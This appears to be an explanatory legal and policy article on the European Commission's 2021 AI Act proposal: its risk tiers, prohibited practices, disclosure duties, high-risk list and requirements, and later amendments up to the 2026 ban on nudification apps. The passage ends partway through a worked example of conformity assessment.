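# The European Commission's April 2021 Proposal for an AI Act and Its Four Risk Tiers

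## What did the Commission propose in April 2021, and did it really have four risk tiers?

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, proposed a regulation on artificial intelligence, usually called the AI Act. A regulation applies directly in every member state. The proposal would have banned a few uses of AI, allowed "high-risk" systems onto the market only if they met certain conditions, required disclosure for some others and left the rest to voluntary codes of conduct. It would also have applied to companies outside the EU if they sold their systems there or if someone in the EU used the systems' output.

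Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but it cannot pass it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt the text, partly through informal bargaining (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). The resulting law, the 2024 Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, 2025). An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

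### Where the proposal came from

Preparatory work began in 2018, when the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to advise it on AI. The group wrote ethics guidelines, which the Commission endorsed in April 2019, and more than 350 organisations tried out a checklist based on them. The proposal's conditions for high-risk systems derive from those guidelines. The group's independence is questionable. Two-thirds of its members represented industry, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that members soon described industry pressure to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations.

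On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that floats policy options before a formal proposal. It divided AI into high-risk applications and everything else. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as health, and the particular use was likely to create significant risks. The digital-rights group Access Now notes in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* that the Commission allowed exceptions and gave hiring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces) as examples. The 2021 proposal replaced this two-part test with lists of products and uses.

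A public consultation on the White Paper ran until 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 contributions: 406 from individuals, 352 from business, 160 from civil society, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. Most respondents preferred a risk-based law to one set of rules for all AI. More than half of those with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, wanted companies to assess their own risks beforehand and authorities to step in afterwards, which is close to what the Commission proposed.

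The Commission then compared several designs in an impact assessment, the study of costs and effects that accompanies its major proposals:

- Option 1: a voluntary labelling scheme.
- Option 2: separate rules for separate sectors, as the need arose.
- Option 3: one law across all sectors, with duties in proportion to risk.
- Option 3+: the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk.
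- Option 4: one law with mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk.

The Commission chose option 3+, partly because of cost. It estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4 percent of its value, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Under option 4, every developer would have faced such costs, including those whose systems could do little harm. These estimates are for an average system, and a small firm with one cheap product would have paid a larger share.

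The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, discussed the one for the AI Act proposal on 16 December 2020 and gave a negative opinion. The Commission substantially revised the assessment, and the Board approved it on 21 March 2021, a month before the proposal appeared.

### What counted as an AI system, and who answered for it

Article 3 defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one of the techniques listed in Annex I and that could, for objectives humans define, generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. The Commission could update the Annex I list on its own.

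Legal AIR's *AI according to the European Commission* sorts those techniques into three groups. The first covers any form of learning from data. The second covers systems that reason from rules and stored knowledge, such as MYCIN, an early program for medical diagnosis. The third covers statistical and optimisation methods, such as those a company might use to schedule deliveries.

Respondents to the consultation had mostly asked for a narrow definition of an "AI system", but the proposal's was broad. The law firm Clifford Chance objected in *The new EU regulation on artificial intelligence system* (2021) that the wording could capture almost any business program. That is a fair reading of Article 3, but meeting the definition had few consequences by itself. A sales forecast built on ordinary statistics would have met it without creating any obligations. The breadth mattered for the uses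 the proposal listed. A lender that scored borrowers with a simple regression, for example, could have faced the same duties as one that used a neural network. Borrowers might think that right, since the decision affects them the same way under either method.

Member states still wanted a narrower definition. In November 2021 the Council's presidency circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021), which also required a system to work out how to reach its objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". The stated aim was to exclude traditional software. The 2024 Act dropped the list of techniques and defines AI as a "machine-based" system that infers how to generate its outputs. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, "machine-based" covers even quantum computers.

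Much of the scheme depends on how the proposal defines *provider* and *user*. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to market it or put it into service under its own name. The user is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for private purposes. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain buys it, the firm is the provider, the chain is the user, and the applicants being ranked are neither.

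Whether a system was high-risk depended on its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends for it, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Providers also had to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only when managing the risks of a system that was already high-risk. Such misuse could not make a system high-risk.

This apparatus comes from product safety law. The EU's New Legislative Framework governs products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under it, the law sets broad requirements and technical standards fill in the detail. The manufacturer declares that a product complies by putting a CE mark on it, and can then sell it throughout the EU. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius contrast this with medicines, which a public authority examines before anyone may sell them. They trace much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision on the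 marketing of products.

### Three levels or four

Most summaries of the proposal show four tiers of risk, but the Commission itself used both three and four. Its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the commentary that precedes the articles, lists three levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, and "low or minimal risk". Its web page of the same day, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), lists "4 different levels": unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Parliament's research service also used four. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that they "adapt" the Commission's levels into four categories for their analysis.

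The two counts differ only at the bottom, where the four-level version splits "low or minimal" in two.

| Four-level label | Level in the memorandum | Part of the proposal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Title II (Article 5) | A ban, with exceptions for some police uses |
| High | High | Title III (Articles 6–51) | Sale or use only after a check against set requirements |
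| Limited | Low or minimal | Title IV (Article 52) | A duty to inform people |
| Minimal | Low or minimal | Title IX (Article 69) | Voluntary codes of conduct |

The proposal had four kinds of treatment, and the four-level picture is a reasonable guide to them but a worse guide to the legal categories. "High-risk" is the only one of these labels that the articles use as a legal term. Title IV covers "certain AI systems", with no mention of how risky they are. The memorandum uses the word "limited" for the duties on systems that are not high-risk, which face "only very limited transparency obligations", while the publicity used it for the risk itself.

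This matters because a system can fall into more than one category. Article 52(4) of the *AI Act* proposal leaves the high-risk requirements intact for systems that also fall under the disclosure rules. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers converses with people, so the provider must make sure they know it is a machine. It is also used to select candidates for employment, which puts it on the high-risk list, so both sets of duties apply. Anyone who treated "limited risk" as a separate tier below "high risk" and placed the chatbot there would have missed most of its obligations.

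The top two tiers also overlap. Title II banned live facial recognition by the police, with some exceptions, but a system allowed under an exception was still high-risk under Title III. A developer would have done better to check each system against all four categories separately than to assign it to one tier.

### Is risk the right thing to sort by?

The Commission defended the design mainly on grounds of proportionality, the principle in the EU treaties that a law should go no further than its aim requires. In the memorandum, it argued that the proposal imposed burdens only where a system was likely to pose high risks to fundamental rights or safety, and that the requirements for those systems were strictly necessary because existing law did not cover the dangers. In Recital 14, one of the numbered explanations before the articles, the Commission wrote that the type and content of the rules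 should match "the intensity and scope of the risks".

That argument works only if the tiers correspond to risk, and they do so unevenly. In engineering, risk usually means the severity of a harm combined with its probability. The proposal applied that measure only in Article 7, which governed additions to the list of stand-alone high-risk uses. The Commission could add a use if its risk, in severity and probability, was at least equal to that of the uses already on the list. New uses were therefore compared with the original entries, but the articles contain no formula explaining how those entries were chosen. Additions also had to fall within eight fixed areas, so adding a dangerous use outside them would have required a new law.

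The other tiers rest on different grounds. The Commission justified the bans by saying that the practices contravene Union values, a moral judgement that needs no estimate of probability. It justified the disclosure duties by the specific danger of manipulation, and never argued that this was a milder form of the danger in the high-risk tier. The scheme is better understood as a set of political judgements about which uses deserve which response. Those judgements may still be right, but calling them levels of risk suggests that they were measured, which the text does not support.

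Access Now had objected to the whole risk-based approach some months before the proposal. The group argued that risk assessment makes sense for a company weighing dangers to its own operations, but that people hold fundamental rights whatever the level of risk, and nobody should trade those rights off against a company's interests. It added that companies would have a motive to play risks down. It pointed to the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, which gives people rights, puts duties on whoever handles their data, and uses risk as a guide to scaling those duties.

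Under its alternative, anyone who wanted to develop or deploy an AI system in any field, public or private, would first have to show through a human rights impact assessment that the system did not violate human rights. The law would also ban uses that no safeguard could make acceptable.

Some of this does not apply to the text that the Commission eventually published. The lists in the annexes determined whether a system was high-risk, so companies would not have chosen their own tier by weighing profits against rights, although the provider did define the intended purpose to which the lists applied. The Commission also accepted that some practices deserve a ban whatever their benefits. A mandatory assessment for every system, which would have required even a supplier of spam filters to prove that its product respects human rights, comes close to option 4, which the Commission rejected because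 of its costs.

Part of the objection still holds. Access Now warned that dangerous applications wrongly classed as low-risk would escape proper oversight, and gave the example of automated gender recognition systems, which guess a person's gender from facial or other features. These systems are often treated as trivial, but they systematically misgender transgender people, and Access Now considers them incompatible with human rights. The proposal's definition of biometric categorisation included sorting people by sex. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius place such systems under Title IV, which required only that the user tell people the system was running. The Commission could have added particular categorisation systems to the high-risk list later, but until it did, telling people would have been enough unless the system served some other listed purpose.

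The disagreement is mainly about whether lawmakers can identify most harmful uses in advance. If they can, a list is cheaper and more predictable than assessing every system. Otherwise, people harmed by an unlisted system must rely on whatever other laws apply.

### Systems without a fixed purpose

Lists of uses also work poorly for general-purpose models. A language model can draft advertisements, rank job applicants and summarise police files, and its developer may not market it for any of these in particular. Under the proposal, the high-risk tier depended on the intended purpose, so a model sold as an all-round text tool was not high-risk, even if some customers would obviously use it to choose whom to hire.

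Article 28 might seem to solve this by passing responsibility down to the customer. A distributor, importer, user or other third party became the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it did one of the following:

- marketed a high-risk system, or put it into service, under its own name;
- changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market or in service;
- substantially modified a high-risk system.

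After a change of purpose or a substantial modification, the original provider was no longer responsible as provider.

Each of these cases starts from a high-risk system. The clause on changed purposes did not cover an employer that bought the all-round text tool, which was not high-risk, and set it to rank applicants. A lawyer could have argued that the employer was putting a new high-risk system into service under its own name. But "putting into service" meant supply or own use for the intended purpose, which the original provider specified, so the employer could have argued that it was only a user of an ordinary product. The text did not make clear which reading was correct.

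Where Article 28 did apply, it could put the duties on the party least able to meet them. A provider had to document its training data, its design choices and the role of any pre-trained models. A customer that rents access to someone else's model knows little about these, and nothing in Article 28 obliged the original developer to help. Vendors also had an incentive to exploit this gap. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that vendors could try to avoid the ban on manipulative systems by selling general-purpose systems for their customers to reconfigure. A vendor could have tried the same with the high-risk list.

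The Council of the European Union resolved the problem in favour of the developers in its November 2021 text. General-purpose systems would count as having no intended purpose, and putting one on the market would not by itself bring it under the law. Under a new Article 52a, whoever marketed or used such a system for a purpose that the law covered, or built it into a product with such a purpose, became the provider. An employer could therefore no longer avoid the law by using a general-purpose system for a covered purpose. But a company could build the model underneath thousands of high-risk products and have no obligations under the regulation, while each of its customers was responsible for a system it had not made.

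Under Article 25 of the 2024 Act, by contrast, anyone who turns a system that was not high-risk, expressly including a general-purpose one, into a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider must cooperate and share information unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. A separate chapter puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models regardless of what the system is for, including technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and the Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

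## What would have been banned, what disclosed, and what left to voluntary codes?

Article 5 of the proposal banned four practices: subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of certain groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by the police in public places. The bans applied to any AI system, whether or not it was on the high-risk list. But each ban covered only practices that met all of several conditions, and much of the early criticism was that few real systems would meet them.

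### Manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) would have banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" in order to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else. Article 5(1)(b) would have banned systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or physical or mental disability, under the same conditions of distortion and harm. Both bans covered selling such a system as well as using it.

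A Commission official gave an example of each in May 2021. In the first, a device in truck cabs plays an inaudible sound to push drivers to drive longer than is safe, and AI finds the frequency that works best. In the second, a doll with a voice assistant leads a child into more and more dangerous behaviour by presenting it as a game. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that these examples "border on the fantastical".

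If the haulage company dropped the sound and instead gave its drivers an app with bonuses for long shifts, the drivers might get just as tired. The first ban would not apply because the drivers would notice the bonuses, and the second would not apply because truck drivers are not a group defined by age or disability.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius object mainly to the harm condition. Under the definition they use, manipulators covertly exploit a weakness in someone's decision-making for their own ends, whether or not anyone is harmed. Harm can also build up slowly, for instance in children who use an app designed to hold their attention, without any single event serious enough to prove. They point out that the law on intimate partner violence, by contrast, has been moving towards considering patterns of control as well as separate assaults.

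Article 5 was worded a little more broadly than this suggests. It did not require the harm to come from a single event or reach a minimum severity, so a regulator could have argued that months of compulsive use were likely to cause psychological harm. That would have been hard to prove, because the regulator would have had to separate the app's effect from everything else in the child's life. The objection is stronger for collective harm. The article mentioned only harm to a person, so it would not have covered a system that swayed an election without hurting anyone in particular.

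The intent requirement raises similar problems. Few vendors would admit that they mean to distort behaviour, and some already disguise their products, such as the stalking software Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention that passes as a tool for tracking one's children. But vendors had to intend only the distortion, as long as harm was likely to result. A toymaker whose doll sets dares to keep children playing could not have defended itself by saying it never wanted anyone injured.

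They also read recital 16 as excluding systems where the distortion arises from how users interact, such as discriminatory ratings on dating apps. That reading goes too far, because the recital only stops a regulator from *presuming* intent when the distortion comes from factors outside the provider's or user's control, and a dating app does control how it turns ratings into recommendations.

Existing law already covered some of this. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, with special protection for people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal extended this protection to decisions unrelated to buying, but its harm condition removed much of what was added. The European Commission did not really deny that the bans were narrow, and argued in its memorandum that data protection, consumer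 and digital services law could deal with other manipulation of adults. *AIA in-depth #2*, from the Dutch organisation ALLAI, concluded that the bans reached only "a very rare and narrow set of practices".

The 2024 Act widened the bans on subliminal techniques and on exploiting vulnerabilities. The first now also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, and the second also covers vulnerabilities due to a person's social or economic situation. Both now apply to systems that distort people's behaviour even if that was not the intent. A recital expressly includes harm that accumulates over time, but the harm must now be "significant".

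### Social scoring

The proposal would have banned social scoring by public authorities and bodies acting for them. It covered systems that rated people's trustworthiness over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score also had to lead to bad treatment, either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to what the person had done. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, described a much broader ban at the launch. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021), she said it would cover any type of system that ranks people on their social behaviour.

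The proposal did not define trustworthiness. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius take it to include competence as well as good faith, which would bring many scores within the ban. The recitals support a narrower reading. In them, the European Commission described the target as scoring "for general purpose" that draws on behaviour in multiple contexts, so a score built for one task might fall outside the ban.

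"Context" is even harder to interpret. A city might use credit card records to rank welfare claimants by their risk of fraud. Those records come from outside the relevant context if it is people's dealings with public authorities, but not if it is money. The city would also say that checking for fraud is a proportionate response, so the other half of the test might not help the claimants. The Commission official gave an easier example, a system for finding children at risk, which would break the rule if it relied on trivial facts about the parents, such as a missed doctor's appointment or a divorce. The proposal's new European Artificial Intelligence Board could have offered guidance, but not a binding interpretation.

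It was also unclear when a score "leads to" an outcome. The vendor could blame the authority that acted on the score, and the authority could reply that the score was only one factor.

The oddest part of the proposed social scoring ban is that it covered only public authorities. Private companies control delivery, telecommunications and transport, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that losing access to these can hurt someone as badly as losing a public service. The 2024 Act addresses this by applying the ban to private bodies too. It also drops the word "trustworthiness" but keeps the test of unrelated contexts, so many more organisations now have to decide what counts as a context.

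### Live identification by the police

Article 5(1)(d) dealt with "real-time" remote biometric identification for law enforcement, such as a network of street cameras with facial recognition. "Real-time" meant that the system captured, compared and identified people without significant delay. Publicly accessible spaces included streets, shops and cinemas, but not online spaces. The police could use such systems only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

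- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting someone suspected of an offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, if the maximum sentence in that country was at least three years.

That list has 32 offences, which range from murder to fraud and product piracy.

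Even for these purposes, the police would have needed a national law allowing the practice, and member states would have been free not to pass one. A court or an independent administrative authority would have had to authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, the police could have started without authorisation and requested it as soon as possible afterwards. Each use would also have had to be limited in time and place.

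Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius ask what "individual use" means. In some countries, intelligence agencies can get a single warrant for a whole organisation or theme, and a police force might have asked for one authorisation to look for every child on a missing persons list. The recitals called for an "express and specific" authorisation, which counts against an open-ended one, but they would not clearly have ruled out a search for a hundred names at one station over a weekend. The proposal also did not explicitly require anyone to publish the number of authorisations.

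They list three larger gaps, one of which is later analysis. The ban would not stop the police from recording a protest and running facial recognition on the footage the next day, though the rules for high-risk systems would apply. The European Commission singled out live use because it may make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from demonstrating, and because it leaves little opportunity to check a match before the police act on it. Only the second reason separates live use from later use, since people who expect the police to search the footage afterwards may also stay at home.

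Another gap is use for other purposes, such as crowd control or public health. This gap matters less because, unless a proportionate national law permits the scanning, the GDPR generally requires consent from every person scanned, which is practically impossible to get.

The third is sales. The ban covered only use, so European companies could go on selling live identification systems to repressive governments. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the French firm Idemia, which sold facial recognition to the Shanghai police, and the Dutch firm Noldus, which sold software for reading facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security. The concern is fair, but stopping such sales requires export controls. A ban on "placing on the market" would not have stopped them, because the proposal defined that phrase as supply on the *Union* market. The Noldus software would also have fallen outside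 a ban on identification systems, because it does not identify anyone.

Many critics wanted a much wider ban. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued Joint Opinion 5/2021. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the two bodies wanted the EU to ban all use of AI to recognise people's features in places open to the public, whatever the purpose. More than 60 campaign groups had jointly made a similar demand. The Commission had itself considered stronger measures. A leaked draft of the 2020 White Paper contained a moratorium on facial recognition, and GRC World Forums reported that the Commission had also dropped an earlier clause against "indiscriminate surveillance".

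The Commission argued that in the three listed situations the public interest outweighs the risks. The disagreement is partly about whether a court order can limit the technology's effects. To find one missing child, a live system has to scan every face that passes, and the cameras and software stay in place after the search. Passers-by cannot tell whether a judge has approved the system's use that day, so the feeling of constant surveillance that worried the Commission would remain. A general ban would avoid this, but it would also rule out using the technology to find the child.

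The proposal would have tightened the law on live facial recognition by police, although some opponents claimed that it legitimised mass surveillance. The existing rules on police data had not led national courts to forbid facial recognition altogether, and the proposal would have replaced those rules with a closed list of permitted uses for live recognition. The critics had a point politically, since a government that wanted live recognition could have presented that list as a European model.

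The 2024 Act keeps the ban and the exceptions but raises the sentence threshold to four years and sets out its own, shorter list of offences. Police must notify the authorities of each use, and the Commission publishes annual figures, which answers the complaint about secrecy. Analysing footage later is still legal but generally needs authorisation too. The Act also bans the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and predicting, solely from someone's profile or personality, that they will commit a crime.

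### What people would have had to be told

Article 52 set disclosure duties for three groups of systems. The Commission had no power to add other groups, so any new disclosure duty would have needed new legislation.

| System | Who owed the duty | Duty | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems meant to interact with people, such as chatbots | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | Where this is obvious; legally authorised crime-fighting, unless the public uses the system to report crimes |
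| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | User | Tell the people exposed to it that the system is running | Biometric categorisation that the law permits for crime-fighting |
| Deepfakes: realistic but false images, audio or video of existing people, places or events | User | Disclose that the content is artificial | Legally authorised crime-fighting; necessity for free expression, the arts or science, with safeguards |

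Putting the chatbot disclosure duty on providers would have made it easier to enforce, because a regulator would have looked for the company that sold the software. California's 2018 bot law applies instead to whoever uses a bot to mislead people about a purchase or a vote, and enforcing a law of that kind can require identifying the person behind an account.

This works when there is such a company. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius test it on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Customers reached it through an API, which let their own software send a prompt and get text back. Suppose a customer uses it to write 280-character posts for Twitter. If OpenAI is the provider, it must make sure readers know that a machine wrote the posts. It could add "#bot" to everything the model writes, which would be absurd for a customer drafting a contract, or train the model to label its text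 as machine-written, which seemed technically daunting.

The customer might be the provider instead. If it runs an automated account that answers people under its own name, it has arguably put a new AI system into service. But if an employee copies the text and posts it by hand, readers are interacting with a person, so the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI system would probably not have applied. The deepfake duty did not cover text, so nobody would have had to tell readers that an AI system wrote it.

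Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest dropping the distinction between provider and user here. A duty on whoever runs the account would be simpler, but it would bring back the problem of identifying that person, which the Commission's design avoided.

Under the 2024 Act, providers of generative systems must mark their output, including text, in a machine-detectable form. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. OpenAI would therefore have to mark the posts, and the customer would have to disclose only some of them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December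 to comply with the marking duty.

The duty to disclose emotion recognition and biometric categorisation seems to have added little, because the GDPR already requires organisations to tell people when they process their personal data in this way and why. The Commission may have had in mind systems that process no personal data. Some developers of advertising screens claim that theirs process none, but courts and regulators elsewhere have rejected that claim for similar technology.

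A notice also doesn't make the system work. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a review of psychological research which found that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. Telling a job applicant that software is reading her face doesn't help her if the software is wrong and she needs the job. The 2024 Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and bans biometric categorisation that infers traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. It keeps the duty to inform people about other uses of these systems.

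It is unclear whom the duty to label deepfakes protected. A label may keep viewers from being fooled, but it does much less for the person in the picture. Consumer law already covers most misleading advertising, and fraud law covers faked evidence. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worry that the duty could extend to a company that generates a generic stock photo of a boardroom, which seems unlikely because the content had to resemble something that exists. Their doubts about enforcement are more serious, because product safety authorities have little experience with image forensics and no clear power to identify the people who post the images.

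### From labels to a ban on "nudification" apps

A label does little to address the harm of fake nude pictures of real people. The 2021 text would have required a company that made one to disclose that it was artificial, but not a teenager who made one of a classmate, because the definition of "user" excluded private activity. The deepfake rule would have placed no duty on the seller of the app.

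In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The agreement followed worldwide anger over non-consensual nudes made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The two bans add to the eight in the 2024 Act, which have applied since February 2025, as Faisal notes in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026).

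The new bans avoid the main weaknesses of the 2021 rules on manipulation. They have no separate harm condition, and a provider cannot escape them by denying its intentions. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system for this purpose. It also breaks the law if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. As safeguards, the recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A user breaks the law only by setting out to make such material.

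How strict this requirement is will depend on what regulators accept as "reasonable and adequate". The safeguards must match the state of the art, which will presumably keep advancing. A developer that releases a model openly probably complies if others must retrain it before it produces nudes, although the same model may then circulate widely.

The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. On the same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It also published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible, said that being transparent about such images was "not nearly enough". A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification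 websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but enforcement will be harder against websites run from outside the EU than against app stores.

### Everything else

The proposal set no requirements for spam filters or video games that used AI unless they also fell under one of its other rules. Under Article 69, the Commission and the member states only had to encourage codes of conduct. Providers, alone or through their associations, could promise to follow some or all of the requirements for high-risk systems. They could also make commitments on matters the proposal did not regulate, such as environmental sustainability, access for people with disabilities or the diversity of their development teams.

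The proposal gave companies little reason to adopt a voluntary code. The European Commission estimated that following one would cost at most as much as complying with the high-risk rules, and probably less, but doing so brought no legal advantage. It could also be legally difficult, because checking whether a system discriminates by ethnicity usually requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. The proposal made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted, a provider that volunteered to meet the same standard for a system that was not high-risk could not use that exception.

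The 2024 Act left the codes voluntary, and in 2026 the Digital Omnibus extended the exception to other providers and to the organisations that use AI systems. However, the bottom tier is no longer free of duties, because the 2024 Act required all providers and professional users to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. The European Union softened this duty in 2026, so providers and professional users must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

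## Which systems were high-risk, and how would they have been checked before sale?

Article 6 of the European Commission's proposal, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), classed an AI system as high-risk if it was part of a product that already needed an outside safety check or if it served one of the uses listed in Annex III.

Under the rule for products, an AI system was high-risk if it met two conditions. It had to be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex II, or be such a product itself, and that law had to require a third party to check the product before sale. Software that controls a lift's emergency brake could qualify, unlike software that picks the lift's music. Annex II also included older laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships, but the proposal did not apply directly to those products.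 The Commission only had to take the high-risk requirements into account when it next wrote detailed rules for them.

Annex III covered stand-alone systems, most of which posed more risk to people's rights than to their physical safety. The European Commission grouped their uses into eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification and categorisation | Identifying people at a distance, live or from recordings |
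| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education and training | Deciding admissions, assessing students |
| Employment | Screening applicants, deciding promotions and dismissals, monitoring workers |
| Essential private and public services | Deciding on welfare benefits, scoring credit, dispatching ambulances |
| Law enforcement | Predicting reoffending, evaluating evidence, lie detection |
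| Migration, asylum and border control | Assessing the risk a traveller poses, helping to examine asylum claims |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges to research and apply the law |

A system was high-risk only if its intended purpose matched a listed use. The last area, for instance, had "democratic processes" in its title but listed only tools for judges, so software for targeting voters was not covered. The proposal also exempted credit-scoring systems that small-scale providers built for their own use. The Commission justified this exemption by the limited scale of the impact, though being wrongly turned down does a borrower no less harm when the lender is small.

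Burri and von Bothmer (2021), in *The New EU Legislation on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal as "clever, well written and balanced". They thought the high-risk category covered most of the algorithms that had recently caused controversy. They also read the list of high-risk systems as legally exhaustive, which would stop the EU's Court of Justice from extending it to other systems. However, they noted that the Court had treated some annexes flexibly before.

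Under Article 7, the Commission could add uses within these areas but not new areas, and the Parliament or the Council could veto an addition. Besides the severity and probability of harm, the Commission had to consider how widely people used the system, whether it had already caused harm, whether those affected could opt out, and how reversible the outcome was. The Commission could probably have added software that sets health insurance premiums, under the area covering essential private services. A companion chatbot for lonely people fits none of the areas, however much harm it might do. The Council of the European Union (2021) rewrote Article 6 in its compromise text to make the logic clearer, and added systems that control digital infrastructure to the list.

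### The requirements

Providers of high-risk systems had to meet requirements in seven articles:

- Article 9, risk management: identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as possible through design, test the system against measures chosen in advance, and tell users which risks remain.
- Article 10, data: train and test the system on suitable data, and examine the data for bias.
- Article 11, documentation: describe the system and its development in enough detail for an authority to check compliance.
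- Article 12, logs: make the system record events automatically while it runs.
- Article 13, instructions: tell users what the system is for, how accurate it is and how well it performs for the people it is meant to assess.
- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that a person can interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an "appropriate" level of each.

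Article 10 attracted the most attention, because it required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Almost no large dataset is free of errors. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite research that found wrong labels throughout the test sets that researchers use to compare models. They add that recital 44 softens the requirement, since data need only be "sufficiently" free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose.

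That is a sensible reading, but recitals only help to interpret the articles. A provider would have had to rely on a recital to escape a rule that carried the proposal's highest fines. The 2024 Act put the qualification in the article itself, which now requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible".

Other requirements were vague, and no recital clarified them. Article 9, for example, required the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but did not specify to whom. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) studied the proposal as a scheme for auditing AI. One of their main recommendations was to turn such concepts into criteria that an auditor could verify.

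### A CV-screening tool, from design to sale

Suppose a software firm wants to sell supermarkets a program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Annex III includes "screening or filtering applications", so the program is high-risk. The firm is the provider and has most of the duties.

The firm first has to build the program to meet the requirements. If it trains the program on past hiring decisions, and managers used to reject people who had taken time off to raise children, the program may learn to do the same, so the firm has to look for such patterns and correct them. It may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find bias. It also has to consider where its customers will use the program, because a program trained on French CVs may misjudge Polish ones. The technical documentation must record what the program optimises for, what trade-offs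 the firm made and how accurate the program is for particular groups.

The firm also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reports that set out who is responsible for what. Many companies already have one. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that about 36,000 IT companies worldwide held certificates under ISO 9001, the best-known standard for such systems.

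Next comes the conformity assessment, which for this program means internal control under Annex VI. The firm checks three things:

1. that its quality management system meets the legal requirements;
2. that the program, as the technical documentation describes it, meets the requirements for high-risk systems;
3. that its development process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match the documentation.

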